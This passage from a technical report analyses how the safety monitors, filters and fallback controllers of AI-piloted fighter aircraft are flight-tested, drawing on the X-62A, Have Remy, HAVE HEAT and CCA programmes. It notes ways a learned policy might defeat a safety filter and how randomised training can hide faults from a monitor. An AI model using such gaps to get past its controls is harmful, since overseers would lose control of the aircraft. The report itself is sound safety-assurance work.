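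In the height test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, and the aircraft stayed between them. In a test of a boundary on the map, the pilot rolled hard towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds while Guardrails had nearly all the control, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to the boundary. Later tests combined the limits, and one lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break through.

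The flights also exposed faults. The filter kept its commands within the g-limit of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured g-force went past it by fractions of a g because the filter used too simple a model of how quickly the aircraft responds. Near the height limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it moved away from a limit, λ fell, the pilot's push counted for more, and the aircraft moved back. The guardrails also began to act further from the floor than necessary, and the aircraft lost a lot of speed in some tests.

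Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable for a first trial of the method on a full-sized aircraft. But a team testing a fallback for approval should decide before the flight how large an overshoot counts as a failure. The speed loss also matters, because a wingman that stays above the floor but ends up slow is an easier target.

A pilot told to try to violate the limits is a good but imperfect stand-in for a bad policy, because a learned policy can change its command 50 times a second and may find a combination of roll and pull that no person would try. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise both software and people, but in these flights it supervised only a person.

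### The X-62A dogfights

In December 2022, four ACE teams flew their agents on the X-62A from varied starting conditions, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving details. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights that month, including some in which a separate programme tested against simulated opponents beyond visual range. The agents also had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

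The programme's best-known figures are 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Sources disagree about which flights the count of 21 includes. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* dates them to three test windows between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights with a crewed aircraft began.

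Against the crewed F-16, the X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met its opponent nose to nose. Some fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. That variety is useful for testing a fallback, which will often have to take over when the aircraft is in a bad position. The programme manager declined to say who won because the results are classified.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most detail about the standards an agent had to meet before flying. The agent was expected to achieve kills in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. It was also assessed on other measures, such as smooth use of the controls. Grounds for stopping an engagement included descending below 10,000 feet and separation of less than 1,000 feet. These standards cover the policy and the range rules. No comparable figure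 for the fallback, such as a minimum share of successful recoveries, appears to be public.

Kohler reports that the pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights, and TWZ quotes a speaker in a DARPA video as saying that the agents broke no training rules. This is good evidence that the agents behaved well in those conditions, but because nobody used the switch, the dogfights did not test whether it would work in a fight. The switch is separate from the automatic safety trips, and public accounts give no count of how often those trips disconnected an agent.

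The agent's task was also easier because the opponent transmitted its position. Search estimates that such data may take fewer than 100 values, while real sensors might produce megabits every second. The flights included no jamming and no uncooperative opponent, so they could not show how a monitor would respond to a false or missing track.

### Have Remy and an unexpected turn

Have Remy, a 2025 project by Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School, trained agents to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, tested them in increasingly realistic simulators and selected at least five for about half a dozen flights that autumn, according to Aerospace America. The students watched the agents from a simulator cockpit before flying with them. In the air, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile.

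Each run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over, so the project practised handing control back to a human many times. But most of these handovers may have been routine, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants have said how many occurred after the agent exceeded a safety limit.

Most manoeuvres were familiar to the fighter pilots, but some were not. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull, but in one case the agent banked right and pushed. This lifted the crew out of their seats in a wide outside turn that ended in a dive. Aerospace America's account doesn't establish whether this was a clever evasion or a mistake. Some of the scenarios were impossible to survive, so even a hit would not show that the manoeuvre was a mistake.

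The aircraft's position matters more to the fallback than the agent's reasons for the turn. If the monitor had raised an alarm halfway through, the fallback would have started in negative g with the nose about to drop. The wingman's team should add states like this to its fallback tests, since a hand-picked set of starting positions would probably leave them out.

The project also tested something close to a confidence monitor. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes new algorithms that measure how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world, and reports more than 100 test points in total. Lockheed Martin hasn't published the algorithms' accuracy or any plan to have them disconnect an agent, so the flights don't count as a test of a fallback triggered by low confidence.

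Have Remy's training method could make that kind of monitoring harder. The engineers randomised the simulated physics, hoping the range would include the real aircraft's behaviour. This helps the policy cope with surprises but widens the range of behaviour that counts as normal. If simulated turn rates for one command vary from 9 to 15 degrees a second, a real rate of 10 will not look unusual, even if a fault has reduced it from the usual 13. A better monitor would compare the aircraft with a simulator fitted to recent flights.

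### HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026, the X-62A flew two campaigns at the same time. In one, HAVE HEAT, an agent used a real infrared sensor to find and follow a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts under the agent's control in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Using a real sensor therefore removed one of the main weaknesses of the dogfight tests.

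Real sensors also create new reasons to fall back. *Search* mentions that infrared cameras can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. The HAVE HEAT reports do not record whether the sensor ever lost the T-38 or, if it did, how the aircraft responded. Engineers could easily test this on the wingman by blocking the sensor feed during an intercept, first for two seconds and then for five, and checking when the monitor acts.

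The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A, which would give a monitor a second track to compare with the infrared one.

HAVE HOLIDAYS bears more directly on fallback. It tested enhanced safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set, Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop adds that the testers evaluated the rules with a third-party agent. That was sensible, because people who write both the agent and the rules may make the same wrong assumption in each. At least one flight carried a pilot and a flight-test engineer, according to a U.S. Air Force photo caption.

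The Air Force has not published the limits, the number of attempts to break them or the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules ever intervened. The Test Pilot School scheduled a research symposium on the X-62A for 11 to 13 August, which might have revealed such details, but no results from it appear to be public as of 5 December 2026.

### VENOM's standard F-16s

The X-62A is a single aircraft with its own safety system. The VENOM programme fits several ordinary F-16s with an autonomy kit that leaves their core software unchanged. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying one of them. A pilot aboard monitors the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

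DARPA doesn't give the number of flights or any results for the switch. Its announcement doesn't mention an automatic disconnection like the X-62A's safety trips. If the pilot's switch is the main safeguard, safety depends on the pilot noticing a problem in time, and the team should test separately whether the pilot does, by creating faults the pilot doesn't expect.

Testing on several aircraft should broaden the evidence, because no two F-16s respond in exactly the same way and a fallback tuned on one may recover more slowly on another. DARPA also plans tests with several aircraft at once, which will raise the question of whether two aircraft that withdraw at the same moment might turn towards each other. This question cannot arise in one-on-one flights.

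### How much the numbers can support

If HAVE HEAT's 27 intercepts were 27 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation used for simulated trials. If the intercepts in each flight tended to succeed or fail together, perhaps because they shared weather and software, there would be only eight independent trials, and the limit would rise to 31 per cent.

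Even this may be too favourable, because the reports don't say how many intercepts the agent attempted. If it attempted 30 and failed in three, the limit would be about 24 per cent, assuming independent trials. An intercept in which the fallback never took over tests only the policy, so it doesn't count as a trial of the fallback.

The table estimates how many flights a team would need, at each campaign's pace, to collect the 59 failure-free fallback trials that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20.

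| Campaign | Flights | Trials reported | Trials per flight | Flights for 59 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 5 | 14 test points | 2.8 | 22 |
| HAVE HEAT | 8 | 27 intercepts | 3.4 | 18 |
| Have Remy | About 6 | Over 100 test points | About 17 | 4 |

The trials differ in length and difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a team can repeat a test much faster against a simulated threat than against a real one, since nobody has to fly the other aircraft back into position. The wingman's team could run most of its fallback trials against simulated opponents and use the expensive flights against real aircraft to check that the results still hold.

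### How flights change the training

Flight results went back into training quickly. TWZ reports that teams reprogrammed the ACE agents almost daily, and AFRL says the safety trips let teams update an agent and fly it again within hours. Lockheed Martin's engineers used their simulator to recreate the behaviour they had seen in flight, which let them find and fix problems in simulation.

One of the ACE corrections concerned closing speed. Pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gun shot, and suggested a rule of thumb that limits the closing speed according to the distance. The engineers added the rule to the training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The company hasn't published the numbers, but a rule of this kind might be:

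closing speed ≤ (distance − 1,000 feet) ÷ 10 seconds

At 3,000 feet the agent could close at up to 200 feet per second, and at 2,000 feet at up to 100. An aircraft that closes at exactly the limit halves its margin above 1,000 feet about every seven seconds and never reaches 1,000 feet. This rule is the barrier condition from run time assurance, where h is that margin and γ is 0.1 per second.

Adding a rule to training changes what the policy usually does, but the policy may still break the rule in an unfamiliar position. The wingman's team could therefore use the rule both in training and in the filter. If training has worked, the filter will rarely act, and each time it does, engineers can see from the recording a position where the policy has not learned the rule.

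Simulators can also omit an obvious rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early ACE simulations let agents overload the airframe, and that the team added a limit before the live dogfights. Any earlier simulated wins that relied on such manoeuvres would have been of little use in a real aircraft.

Rapid software changes make it harder to accumulate flight evidence. More than 100,000 lines changed over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight, so no version of the software can have flown all 21. The X-62A's safety trips stayed the same, so evidence about them could accumulate while the agents changed. A confidence monitor is also a safety mechanism, but its threshold depends on the policy, so it may need new trials after every retraining. The fallback manoeuvre may stay fixed for years, so the team should keep separate counts of trials for the manoeuvre and the monitor.

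Engineers can also use recorded switches to improve the simulator. If the wingman loses 1,700 feet in a recovery where the simulator predicted a loss of 1,500, the engineers should find out why and, until they know, start recoveries at least 200 feet higher.

### Flying without a pilot aboard

In every campaign described so far, someone in the cockpit could take control and land, but CCA have no one aboard. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a February 2026 flight of the YFQ-42A that lasted more than four hours, in which an operator switched on the mission autonomy from a ground console and sent it mission-level commands. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes a summer exercise at Creech Air Force Base, where YFQ-44As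 flew several sorties and took part in simulated scenarios alongside crewed aircraft, and operational testers collected data.

The October flight with the F-22 came closest to the imagined wingman's situation. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the YFQ-44A's own software turned the pilot's broad instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay. There appears to be no public account of a fallback taking over from the mission autonomy in any of these flights, either in a planned test or in an emergency.

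Before the safety pilot leaves the cockpit, the team should show that the automatic fallback works without the pilot's help. It can test this by setting the fallback's altitude limit above the pilot's. Suppose the fallback must keep the aircraft above an artificial floor of 15,000 feet, and the safety pilot agrees to take over only at 13,000. A wingman diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 410 feet each second and needs some 1,500 feet to recover, so the fallback has to start by 16,500 feet. If it does nothing, the aircraft reaches 13,000 feet 8.5 seconds after passing that height. With two seconds to react and the same 1,500 feet to recover, the pilot levels out at about 10,700 feet, well above the real range floor of 5,000. Every such takeover counts as a failure of the fallback, even if the pilot recovers smoothly.

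Pilots also notice things that a monitor was not designed to measure. The crew on the Have Remy flight felt the negative g at once, while an operator on the ground would at most have seen a number change on the display. The team should list everything in the crew's reports from the earlier steps that made a pilot uneasy, and decide which of those signs the monitor or the supervisor's display needs to include.

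Removing the pilot lets the team accept more risk to the aircraft, but the opposing pilot and people on the ground remain exposed. It is also a large change, so it makes sense to return to a simulated opponent for the first uncrewed fallback tests. The operators could then deliberately cut the data link during a withdrawal, first for a few seconds and later until the wingman has landed. Crewed tests rarely cover a fallback that continues to landing, because on the X-62A the fallback ends once the pilot has control. An uncrewed wingman has to finish the turn, reach its holding area, stay there and land, with nobody aboard to take over if something goes wrong.
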